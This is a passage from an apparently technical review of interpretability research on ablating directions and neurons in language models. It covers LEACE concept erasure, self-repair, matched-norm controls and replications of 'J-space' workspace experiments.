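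| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (such as subject or object) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
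| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

How well a probe could read a property had almost no correlation with how much BERT relied on it (p = 0.871). Named entities were the easiest property to read, but removing that information lowered performance by only 11 points. Removing grammatical role, the hardest property to read, lowered it by 87.

With only six properties, though, only a very strong correlation could have reached statistical significance. The probe scores also have different baselines, since always guessing the most common label gets 86% on named entities. Phrase boundaries are a more convincing individual case. The probe identified them far more accurately than guessing would, and removing the information about them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using this information in earlier layers. If so, the null result applies only to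 the layer where they removed it.

The control also weakens the evidence from the largest effect, which came from removing grammatical role. That removal took out 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, leaving little information of any kind, and random removal did almost as much damage. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal. Coarse part of speech is a much better example of a property the model uses, because removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points in the main experiment, while random removal lowered it by fewer than 5.

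### Erasing a concept in one step

The counts in the table overstate how many dimensions these properties need. A classifier's direction depends on the noise in the activations as well as on the property, so each round may remove only part of the signal. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, replaces the repeated training with a formula:

h' = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how the entries vary together. Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average, rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, selects the part related to the concept with the projection P, and undoes the rescaling. It then subtracts the result from h. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a concept with two values, P selects at most one direction in the rescaled space.

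After LEACE is applied, activations with and without the concept have the same average, and a linear probe trained on them in the usual way learns nothing about the concept. Directional ablation along the difference between the two averages also makes the averages equal, but LEACE changes the activations as little as possible.

The guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose the activations with a concept are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those without it are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so logistic regression can do no better than give every point a probability of 50%. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. MLPs can compute functions of this kind, so a model may still be able to use a concept after experimenters have made it undetectable to linear probes.

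### Self-repair

When researchers remove something partway through a model, later layers can also react to the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer in two ways:

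- **The direct effect** is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer.
- **The total effect** is how far that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the rest of the model respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers that rely on the missing output should also do worse. To find out why it was smaller, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later layer again after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more than in the intact model. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes restored about 70%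 of the lost score.

The compensation was also quite regular. Layer 23's original direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation that followed its removal. The developers had trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would otherwise be a natural explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that components sometimes fail during training anyway, which would favor having a backup. They removed the output of whole layers and left open whether individual features have backups too.

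Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, made smaller ablations, replacing the output of one attention head at a time. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary training text and repeated the test on other models. They define self-repair as the difference between the expected and actual drop in the correct token's score. If a head adds 0.5 to that score and removing the head lowers it by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3.

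For many heads in later layers, the model compensated somewhat when the head was removed, but the repair was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, the correction exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. The average rate of repair is therefore a poor predictor of what happened on any particular prompt.

Some of the repair did not involve a backup at all. The model rescales the final vector before scoring tokens, and removing a head tends to make that vector shorter. The rescaling then amplifies everything else. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after ablation, the change in the correct token's score is:

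change = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original score is 15, the removed head contributed 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% amplification makes up for more than half of the loss, although no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect. The rescaling that follows directional ablation can hide a loss in the same way.

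Another part of the repair came from a small set of neurons that differed from prompt to prompt. These neurons normally erase what earlier components have written, so they had less effect when there was less to erase.

### Layers that undo each other's work

More recent work suggests that correction of this kind is part of normal processing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. The pattern was absent early in training and strengthened over time.

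The researchers then changed the strength of one layer's output and observed the next layer. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more. For some layers, mostly early ones, removing the output made the next layer write in the missing output's direction, partly replacing it. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a layer's whole output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this replacement may have a different cause from the corrections the model makes normally.

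They also calculated how the next layer responds to a small disturbance along each direction, which is more relevant to ablation. The fifty directions that contributed most to a layer's output, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance, fell mostly into two groups. The next layer increased disturbances along directions in the first group by about half and cancelled those in the second almost exactly. If that result extends to ablation, removing a component of 2 along a direction in the second group would lead the next layer to add about 2 back. But the calculation is a linear approximation, so it may not hold for ablation, which can be a large change.

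These corrections could also explain some null results. Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only the one for millions. They have not tested this directly. If they are right, ablating a rejected candidate would have little effect because the next layer would have removed it anyway.

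### Facts spread over many neurons

Researchers can test how widely a model distributes a fact by switching off individual neurons. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so switching it off removes its contribution along that vector's direction but leaves whatever other neurons add there.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpreted neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the output, using the J-lens to read their output vectors. They tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but readable.

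A distributed fact can still be intelligible. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have little in common, but the neuron has the same function in both. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their results are evidence that a fact is stored in more than one place, but they are compatible with those places having recognisable meanings.

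A model may need only a small share of its neurons at each token, but that share can still be a large number of neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9% but left 320 active neurons in each layer. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same limit on error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token grew about twentyfold.

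Some results do suggest that a function can depend on a single neuron. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons that respond consistently to one person or thing across differently worded prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing such a neuron stopped the model from recalling facts about that entity but left its recall of other entities intact. The evidence was less clear in other model families. But in *Darkness Visible* (2026), switching off neurons that an earlier method had identified as storing facts raised the probability of the correct answer on 17 of 20 prompts, by as much as 24 percentage points, and lowered it on only one. The earlier method had picked out neurons with a large influence on the answer, but for most of these facts the influence was harmful.

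Models cannot compensate for every loss, either. Across 21 models, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found tiny sets of neurons, sometimes only three, whose removal ruined every ability tested. The same neurons were critical whatever the input text, so the whole model seems to depend on them, and they are unlikely to store particular facts. Only some functions are redundant, so researchers have to test for redundancy in each case.

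A model can answer a question wrongly while still storing the fact, just as it can answer correctly after losing a part it normally uses. Unlearning methods train a model to forget hazardous material. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

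### Removing directions across many layers

Defenders of the J-space account can reply that their ablation gives the model less chance to repair the damage than the ablations in the experiments above. It selects directions separately at each token position and removes them across a band of layers. If a layer inside the band writes "spider" back into the residual stream, the next layer's ablation removes it again, as long as "spider" is among the ten most active vectors.

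In the exchange experiments, later layers appeared to rebuild a concept in the J-space from what lay outside that space. An ablation at a single layer would still allow this rebuilding, but ablations across a band of layers should prevent most of it.

Redundancy does not undermine the main result either. Spare copies and self-repair make a component look less important than it is, so they cannot explain why accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero despite any compensation by the model.

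But the J-space account also relies on null results for its claim that recall and fluent writing largely do not need the J-space, and the objection still applies to those results. A model might normally use the J-space to recall a capital city and switch to another route only when the J-space is removed. It would then still answer correctly after the ablation, even though the intact model relied on the J-space. Removing directions at more layers cannot rule this out if the other route lies outside the J-space.

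Compensation is less of a concern for the line-break experiment, because there was no sign in the J-lens readings that the model was using the J-space to keep count. For tasks where J-lens vectors are active, researchers could use the test from *The Hydra Effect* to check whether other components contribute more to the answer after the ablation than before. If they do not, the ability that remains probably never depended on the J-space.

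The ablation also leaves part of the J-space intact, because it removes only the most active vectors and exempts the most likely next words. Layers after the band can still rebuild what the ablation removed. Removing more vectors at more layers could reduce some of these problems, but it would also do more general damage, as removing 738 random directions from BERT showed.

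## The case that ablation damage is easily misread

Sceptics of ablation worry that general damage to a model can be mistaken for the loss of one ability. Researchers have ways to tell the two apart, but few experiments use all of them.

### States the model never meets

Training adapts each layer to the activations that earlier layers normally produce, but an ablation can produce different ones. Suppose two components of the residual stream, a and b, are always equal, with both at 2 on some texts and −2 on the rest. A later neuron outputs b − a − 1 when that number is positive and 0 otherwise, so it always outputs 0 on ordinary text. The table shows what happens when a researcher changes only a, on a text where both components are normally 2.

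| Intervention | a | b | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Directional ablation of a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean ablation of a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Taking a from a text where it is −2 | −2 | 2 | 3 |

After the ablation, the neuron adds something to the residual stream that it never added during training, and the model might fail a task unrelated to *a*. Mean ablation has the same effect here, because the average of 2 and −2 is also 0.

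The J-space experiments show signs of such general damage. When Gurnee and colleagues asked models to describe experiences, they ablated only the first third of the workspace layers, because removing more vectors or working in later layers tended to make the replies incoherent. In Haiku 4.5, the replies became less coherent before their content changed in any other way. An ablation strong enough to show an effect may therefore be only slightly weaker than one that breaks the model, and in a small model, any ablation strong enough to show an effect may also break it.

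One check is to measure fluency at several ablation strengths. The J-space ablation does fairly well on this, since the ablated models still wrote coherent short stories and an AI grader rated them only modestly worse. The specific wrong answers in the exchange experiments are also hard to attribute to general damage, but they are weaker evidence about ablation, because an exchange gives later layers a familiar kind of input, with one concept in place of another, whereas an ablation leaves a gap.

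### How little a random direction removes

The usual control is to remove a random direction and check that the ability survives. This control is weak because a random direction carries almost none of the activation.

Let r be a random unit vector in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely. The squares of its entries add up to 1:

r₁² + r₂² + … + r_d² = 1

No entry differs from the others on average, so each square averages 1/d. Now choose the axes so that the first one points along the activation h. The dot product h·r is then ‖h‖r₁, which gives:

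average of (h·r)² = ‖h‖² × average of r₁² = ‖h‖² / d

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, an activation of length 64 has a squared length of 4,096. Removing a random direction reduces the squared length by 1 on average, which shortens the activation from 64 to about 63.99. For about 95% of random directions, the reduction in squared length is less than 4. By contrast, removing a direction that carries 5% of the squared length reduces it by about 205.

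Removing more random directions increases the total amount removed only slowly. Ten of them remove about 10 in total, and it would take about 205 to match the single meaningful direction. If ablating ten active directions ruins a task and ablating ten random ones does not, we can conclude that losing ten dimensions is harmless in itself, but not that the task would survive some other change as large as ablating the active directions.

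The same problem affects controls that use real J-lens vectors for arbitrary words. In one experiment from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), the control removed the J-lens vectors for ten random tokens, and the three models kept 87–97% of the answers they had gotten right before. The control removed as many directions as the ablation, but vectors for words unrelated to the text are probably much less active than the ones the ablation selected, so the control probably removed less of the activation.

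### Controls of the same size

A matched-norm control changes the activation by the same amount as the ablation. If the ablation changes h by a vector δ, the simplest version adds a random vector of that length:

h″ = h + ‖δ‖r

Adding a random vector still differs from ablation in that it lengthens the activation h instead of shortening it. Suppose h has length 10 and the ablation removes a component of length 3. The squared length falls from 100 to 91, so the length falls to 9.54. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to h, so adding one of length 3 raises the squared length to about 109 and the length to 10.44. When the next layer rescales its input to a standard length, it amplifies what remains after ablation by about 5%, but in the control it shrinks the original activation by about 4%.

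A more serious problem is that random directions may have little effect on models. Sonnet 4.5's MLP blocks, for instance, amplify J-lens vectors much more than random directions, so a random change of equal size could do less harm simply because later layers barely respond to it.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tried controls built from directions the model does use. They collected a dictionary of the model's activations on unrelated text. At each token position, they weakened the one or ten dictionary entries that best matched the current activation, and they scaled each change to match the size of the J-space ablation at the same layer and position. In other versions, they used features from a sparse autoencoder or first removed the J-lens components from the dictionary.

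When Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 narrated their stream of consciousness, J-space ablation sharply reduced their use of experiential language, while changes of equal size in other directions (matched-norm controls) left it near its normal level. The reasoning experiments had weaker controls. The one on two-hop questions used random directions for comparison, and the one on a set of fourteen tasks used an intact Haiku 4.5.

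### Harder tasks fail first

Even a control of the right size leaves another problem, because any damage tends to affect hard tasks before easy ones. Suppose a model must choose between two answers, and before any damage the correct answer leads by 4 on an easy question and by 1 on a hard one. Damage adds a random number to the lead, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The model answers correctly if the lead stays above 0.

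| Damage (s) | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 84% | 60% |

At s = 2, the model keeps almost all of the easy ability but loses much of the hard one, even though the damage was the same for both. If the easy question tests recall and the hard one tests reasoning, a researcher could mistake this difference for evidence that the ablation removed a reasoning mechanism.

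Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries. They usually look for a double dissociation, in which one injury harms ability A but spares B, and another harms B but spares A. If A were just harder than B, both injuries should harm A first. The same argument applies to models, except that which tasks become hard may depend on whether the damage is to early or late layers. Also, a researcher who tries hundreds of directions will find some pairs that show this pattern by chance, so any such pair needs a second test on new questions.

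Of the J-space experiments, the one on naming or avoiding an implied country comes closest to a double dissociation. Removing the country's J-lens vector from early layers harmed only avoidance, while removing it from late layers harmed only naming.

The late-layer result is less informative than it looks, because Gurnee and colleagues scored both tasks by the probability of the same word. Anything that makes the model less likely to say "France" will lower its score for naming France and raise its score for avoiding it. The early-layer result is harder to explain this way, because removing the vector for "France" made the model more likely to say the word.

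The way the researchers selected items could still have contributed to the result. They kept only items on which the intact model named the concept with a probability of at least 0.85 and, when told to avoid it, said it with a probability of at most 0.15. Any disturbance would tend to move such extreme probabilities towards the middle. However, suppressing another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect, so this artefact is unlikely to explain the whole result.

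The evidence for the broader claim about reasoning lacks the converse result, an ablation outside the J-space that harms recall or fluent writing but spares two-hop questions. The comparison with Haiku 4.5 partly fills this gap. Under ablation, Sonnet 4.5 fell well below intact Haiku on seven of the fourteen tasks but stayed at or near its own normal score on five others. If ablation had only made Sonnet somewhat weaker overall, its scores would probably have fallen more evenly. However, a damaged large model and an intact small one may do poorly on different tasks.

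### Comparing tasks at equal damage

A researcher can also equalise the damage by picking a reference measure, such as how well the model predicts ordinary text, and strengthening the control until it harms that measure as much as the ablation does. If the ablation still harms reasoning more than the control does, general damage is a much less likely explanation.

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) instead compared each loss with the model's normal performance on the same task. They studied binding, or keeping track of who did what to whom. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts, so a model needs more than a list of active concepts to tell them apart. The comparison task was a simple form of recall, in which the model had to identify which of the two people matched a professional cue.

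They measured performance as the correct answer's average lead over its rival in log-odds, a scale that keeps distinguishing between answers even when the model is nearly certain. The damage specific to binding is then:

deficit = (fall in binding lead / normal binding lead) − (fall in recall lead / normal recall lead)

Suppose the binding lead falls from 2 to 1 and the recall lead from 6 to 4.5. Recall has lost more in absolute terms, but binding has lost 50% of its lead and recall only 25%, so the deficit is 0.25. Comparing proportional losses removes differences of scale, but it does not fully correct for differences in difficulty, since general damage may take a larger share of a small lead than of a large one.

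Dawlah and colleagues removed each activation's ten most active lens directions and, as a control, removed ten random directions instead. Removing the lens directions harmed binding in particular in Gemma-3-27B-IT, with three variants of the lens, but not in Qwen3.6-27B or Gemma-3-12B. The positive result shows that the test can detect such damage. The negative results are harder to interpret because the ablation was limited to a single layer, and later layers could have restored the missing content, as we would expect from the work on self-repair.

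### What a score can hide

A difference in answer format can look like a difference in ability. The five tasks that survived heavy J-space ablation were answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and copying an answer from a passage. The seven that suffered most were decoding a cipher, completing analogies, summarising, translating, writing sonnets, and answering trivia and two-hop questions. The division between shallow and flexible tasks is almost the same as that between selecting an answer and producing one.

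Asking the same questions in both formats would separate the two. Format could explain some of the contrast, as could the rule that protects the model's likely outputs from ablation. Format is unlikely to explain all of it, since the ablated model still writes fluent text.

Changes in answer format can also hide damage or create an apparent improvement. *JLence*, a GitHub project that attempts to reproduce the J-space results on small open models, reports that ablation preserved reasoning scores and sometimes raised them. Scores rose because ablation removed the models' habit of answering with a row of underscores, like the blank on an exam paper, so more of the replies contained an answer.

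Correct guesses make losses on multiple-choice tests look smaller than they are. If ablation lowers accuracy on four-option questions from 90% to 50%, the model keeps 56% of its original score. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model keeps only (50 − 25) / (90 − 25), or 38%, of its advantage over guessing. This correction would not change the conclusion that J-space ablation left some tasks largely intact, because scores on those tasks barely changed.

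Accuracy can miss damage when a model starts with a perfect score. If ablation cuts the correct answer's lead from 6 to 2, it is still the top answer and accuracy stays at 100%. Accuracy also cannot fall if it is already zero. Wang and Reid asked Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, to name an author who wrote in the language of a passage. Huginn got none of eight right, so no intervention could have lowered its score.

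AI graders add another source of error. Jalal-Kamali used a panel of six models to label replies, then had it regrade 216 of them. The panel reproduced 96.3% of the labels with the original instructions, but 86.6% without a note on what each request was meant to test. Telling graders what the experimenter is looking for can therefore shift results by several points, which matters when the effect of an ablation is equally small.

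### A split-half test

Jalal-Kamali's August 2026 experiment on clarifying questions in Llama-3.3-70B shows how to rule out several of these problems. With 8,192 dimensions and only 100 requests, a direction can easily separate clarifying questions from other replies by chance. Jalal-Kamali therefore split the requests into two halves, computed the direction from one half and tested its removal on the other, then swapped the halves and repeated the experiment.

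| Replies with a clarifying question | Intact model | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second test half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Each request went through all three conditions, which allows a more sensitive test than comparing totals. In the first half, removing the fitted direction stopped the clarifying question on 14 requests and introduced one on 2. If the ablation had no effect, each of the 16 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶, or about 0.004. In the second half, all 18 changes went the same way, which would have a probability of about 0.000008 under the same assumption.

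The two halves also produced similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Ridge regression, a more elaborate fitting method, separated the held-out requests about equally well, but its two directions had a similarity of only 0.29. Predictive accuracy alone would not have shown that ridge regression was less stable.

The grading seems good enough for effects of this size. The panel agreed only moderately on requests of this kind (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But when Jalal-Kamali regenerated replies to 50 requests without any intervention, 48 received the same label as before. The ablation lowered the rate of clarifying questions by 24 percentage points in one half and 36 in the other, much more than the explanatory note's 6.9-point effect on labels for this category.

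The control is the weakest part of the experiment. The paper describes the random direction as having "equal norm", but this means only that both directions were unit vectors, and removing them may have changed the activations by different amounts. Removing the random direction altered the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies, which Jalal-Kamali takes as evidence that the intervention was not inert. However, a tiny change can tip a close choice between two words, after which the rest of the reply diverges, so altered wording is weak evidence of the size of the change. The experiment also measured only one behaviour, so it cannot show that the ablation left others unchanged.

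### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic invited several outside researchers to comment on the J-space paper. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts the J-space paper's central scientific claim. He believes that models have a "cognitive space", a working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-lens gives useful but imperfect access to it.

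He expects the imperfections in J-lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for reading. A J-lens vector only roughly matches the model's own direction for a concept, so ablating it removes only part of the concept. Subtracting more than the full component could compensate, but it would also push the activation further along the part of the vector that doesn't match the model's direction.

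Nanda's team found that when Qwen3.6-27B read puns and other ambiguous sentences, its J-lens readouts included Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean". Ablating these tokens' vectors had little effect. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, although Nanda warns that steering can simply break a model.

Nanda also considers a rival explanation for the multi-hop results. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might detect in parallel that the topic is French and that the answer should be a capital, and add the two together, rather than go from champagne to France and then to Paris. Removing the vector for "France" would then damage the answer because "France" and "Paris" share a component, even though France was never an intermediate step. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude, where swapping the intermediate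 worked better than swapping the answer in the layers between the two steps.

He has stronger doubts about experiments that ablate words connected with being tested and then let the model write at length. A model that cannot say "fictional" may behave differently just because the word is missing from its own earlier text, which affects what it does next.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache accept that J-space ablation selectively impairs flexible reasoning. One of the further tests they proposed adapts an experiment on conditioning. In people, linking two events across a delay seems to require conscious access. In the adapted test, the model reads word sequences in which the first word determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. Preliminary results from Anthropic suggest that J-space ablation harms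 the model's predictions at longer gaps but not when the two words are adjacent. But a longer gap may also make the task harder, so this result needs a control that matches difficulty.

Another of their proposals might avoid that problem. It contrasts two rules in one sequence. The local rule is about which item usually follows the last one, while the global rule is about the whole pattern and may predict a different item. Researchers could adjust the two predictions until they were equally hard for the intact model, then ablate.

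Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long call the model's true workspace, if it has one, the W-space, and expect the J-space to match it only partly. The J-space has separate vectors for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", and others for punctuation, while the W-space might have one representation for dogs and another for a dog that is doing something. Ablating the J-space could therefore miss some of the workspace and remove things outside it, which would distort any experiment that targets the J-space as a whole.

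### Replications on open models

Nanda's review includes a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen3.6-27B. They computed the J-lens from 25 prompts and tested reading and swapping concepts, but did not test removing the whole J-space.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared across languages | Replicated, for both reading and exchanging |
| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
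| Verbal report after an exchange | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Multi-hop recall | Exchanging the answer worked better than exchanging the intermediate |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda suggests that experimental error or a less capable model could explain the two failures. He attributes the multi-hop result to questions that were too easy because they used pairs with closely related vectors, such as France and Paris. So the explanation he rejects for Claude may be correct for some questions in Qwen.

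Wang and Reid got closer to the original exchange results with the same model. Exchanging one concept for another produced the intended answer in 42% of 192 trials, compared with 40% in Sonnet 4.5. Ablation caused a smaller loss than the near-total one in Sonnet. Removing the vector for the concept in the question left 72% of previously correct answers correct, and removing the ten vectors that best reconstructed each activation left 64%. The control with ten random tokens left 97%, so the loss is real, but these were not the two-hop questions on which Sonnet failed, and the figures do not measure the same effect.

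They also tested Ouro, a model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Removing one concept's vector during the second pass changed none of 42 correct answers, because later passes reconstructed the concept. Removing ten vectors in that pass left only 6 of the 42 answers correct, so an experiment that removed only one vector would have missed the damage.

*JLence* reports the clearest failure to replicate, in tests on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the models named, as in Claude, but unlike in Claude, it also made them continue a Spanish passage in French. On Gemma-2-9b-it, exchanging "France" for "China" also made the model name Beijing as the capital of Germany.

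The project ablated a fixed set of 40 directions in layers 15 to 32 of Gemma-2-9b-it, whereas the original method chooses directions separately at each position.

| Fall in score on Gemma-2-9b-it | J-space directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Automatic tasks | 17.4% | 42.9% |

*JLence* treats this as evidence against selectivity because the two ablations harmed reasoning about equally. But for a similar loss of reasoning, removing the J-space directions did less than half as much harm to automatic tasks as the other ablation did. This suggests selectivity, roughly as the J-space account predicts.

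The random control looks suspect, though. Forty random directions should carry only about 1% of the squared length of a 3,584-dimensional activation, so it is surprising that removing them did so much harm, especially to the easier tasks. On the smaller Qwen models, where the project did choose directions at each position, the random control again did at least as much damage as the J-space ablation. A larger test with the original method and matched-norm controls would be needed to tell whether small models lack selectivity or these experiments were too noisy to detect it.

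## Does factual recall survive?

Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the tasks that a model can perform without its J-space. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that two-hop questions depend on the J-space. Only two of the fourteen tasks in their broadest test are ordinary tests of knowledge stored in the weights. Ablation barely changed Sonnet 4.5's score on one and sharply lowered its score on the other.

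### How a model recalls a fact

Researchers think recall has two stages, both visible in the Michael Jordan example. First, MLPs in the early and middle layers add facts about a subject at the position of its name. Attention heads then copy the relevant fact to the last position.

Beckmann describes how an MLP could do its part. One matrix detects patterns, such as "Michael" together with "Jordan", and an activation function suppresses weak matches. A second matrix holds a stored vector for each pattern. The MLP multiplies each stored vector by the strength of the match and adds the results to the stream:

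MLP output = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …

Here m is the strength of a match and r is the stored vector. Suppose the text matches "Michael Jordan" with strength 2, and the stored vector contains 1 unit of "plays basketball" and 0.8 units of "Chicago Bulls player". The MLP then adds 2 units of the first fact and 1.6 units of the second, regardless of which fact the question is about. This example is idealised, since models usually spread a fact over many neurons. Attention heads can also store associations in their weights.

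This account suggests one way recall could survive J-space ablation. The J-lens shows little readable content in roughly the first 38% of a model's layers. If the model attaches the facts to the subject in those layers, an ablation in later layers can disrupt only the copying and use of those facts.

### Choosing, copying and producing an answer

Three of the fourteen tasks ask factual questions. MMLU asks multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. SQuAD asks questions whose answers are phrases in a supplied passage. TriviaQA asks trivia questions, which models normally answer from memory. Gurnee and colleagues show the scores as bars and describe them in words, so the table also describes them in words.

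| Test | What the model does | Answer in the prompt? | Score under heavy ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Chooses a letter | Yes, among the options | At or near the intact model's |
| SQuAD | Copies a phrase | Yes, in the passage | At or near the intact model's |
| TriviaQA | Produces an answer | No | Well below that of intact Haiku 4.5 |

SQuAD mainly tests reading, so a model could still do well on it after losing some factual recall. MMLU requires stored knowledge, but the answer options make the task easier. A model that cannot produce "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia may still recognise it in a list, because reading the name can help it retrieve facts about the city. It can also rule out options it can identify as wrong. The MMLU result therefore shows only that the ablated model can recognise correct answers.

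The paper's wording reflects this difficulty. It says a model can solve the tasks where performance held up by shallow classification, comparison or "factual recall", but it also says the tasks where performance dropped, which include TriviaQA, require "recall or free-form generation grounded in inferred content".

The two may be compatible because many trivia questions contain a hidden step. "In which country was the author of *Dracula* born?" requires the model to identify Bram Stoker before it can answer "Ireland". If the ablation mostly caused errors on questions like this, the drop on TriviaQA would be further evidence that it impairs multi-step reasoning, and simple recall might be intact. Gurnee and colleagues could check this by scoring questions that name their subject separately from questions that only describe it.

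### The protected answer

The ablation procedure may also favour simple recall, because it spares the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely outputs. "Paris" is one of those outputs when someone asks for the capital of France, so its vector is kept. It is also kept when someone asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, but the ablation can then remove the vector for "France", which the model needs to reach the answer but is unlikely to output next.

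Recall could therefore survive while two-hop reasoning fails, even if both depend equally on the J-space. This is a possible flaw in the design, not a published finding. The table shows what would happen if each question needed every J-lens vector listed for it.

| Vectors removed | One-step question (needs "Paris") | Two-hop question (needs "France" and "Paris") |
|---|---|---|
| Active vectors, except likely outputs | Correct | Wrong |
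| All active vectors | Wrong | Wrong |

How much the exemption protects recall depends on where it applies. If it applies separately at each position, it protects "basketball" at the end of "Michael Jordan plays", where that word is a likely output, but probably not at "Jordan", where the likely next words include "was" and "played". The ablation could then disrupt the first stage of recall, if the model represents the fact at "Jordan" with a J-lens vector.

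The exemption cannot explain why the ablated model did well on MMLU and poorly on TriviaQA, because it would tend to produce the opposite result. On MMLU, the likely outputs are letters, so the exemption protects "A" and "B" but not the names of the correct answers. On TriviaQA, it should protect at least the first token of any correct answer that the intact model would give.

Measuring how much the exemption matters requires simple one-step questions, free-form answers and an ablation without the exemption. Wang and Reid come closest to such a test. Their ablation appears to reuse the 64 one-step questions from their version of the France-to-China test, since its results cover 42 and 28 questions, the same numbers that the models Ouro and Huginn answered correctly. They also seem to have removed vectors without exempting likely outputs.

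| Answers still correct after removal of | Qwen3.6-27B (of 36) | Ouro (of 42) | Huginn (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector for the concept in the question | 26 | 30 | 17 |
| The vector for the answer | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| The ten vectors that best reconstruct the activation | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| The vectors for ten random tokens | 35 | 37 | 26 |

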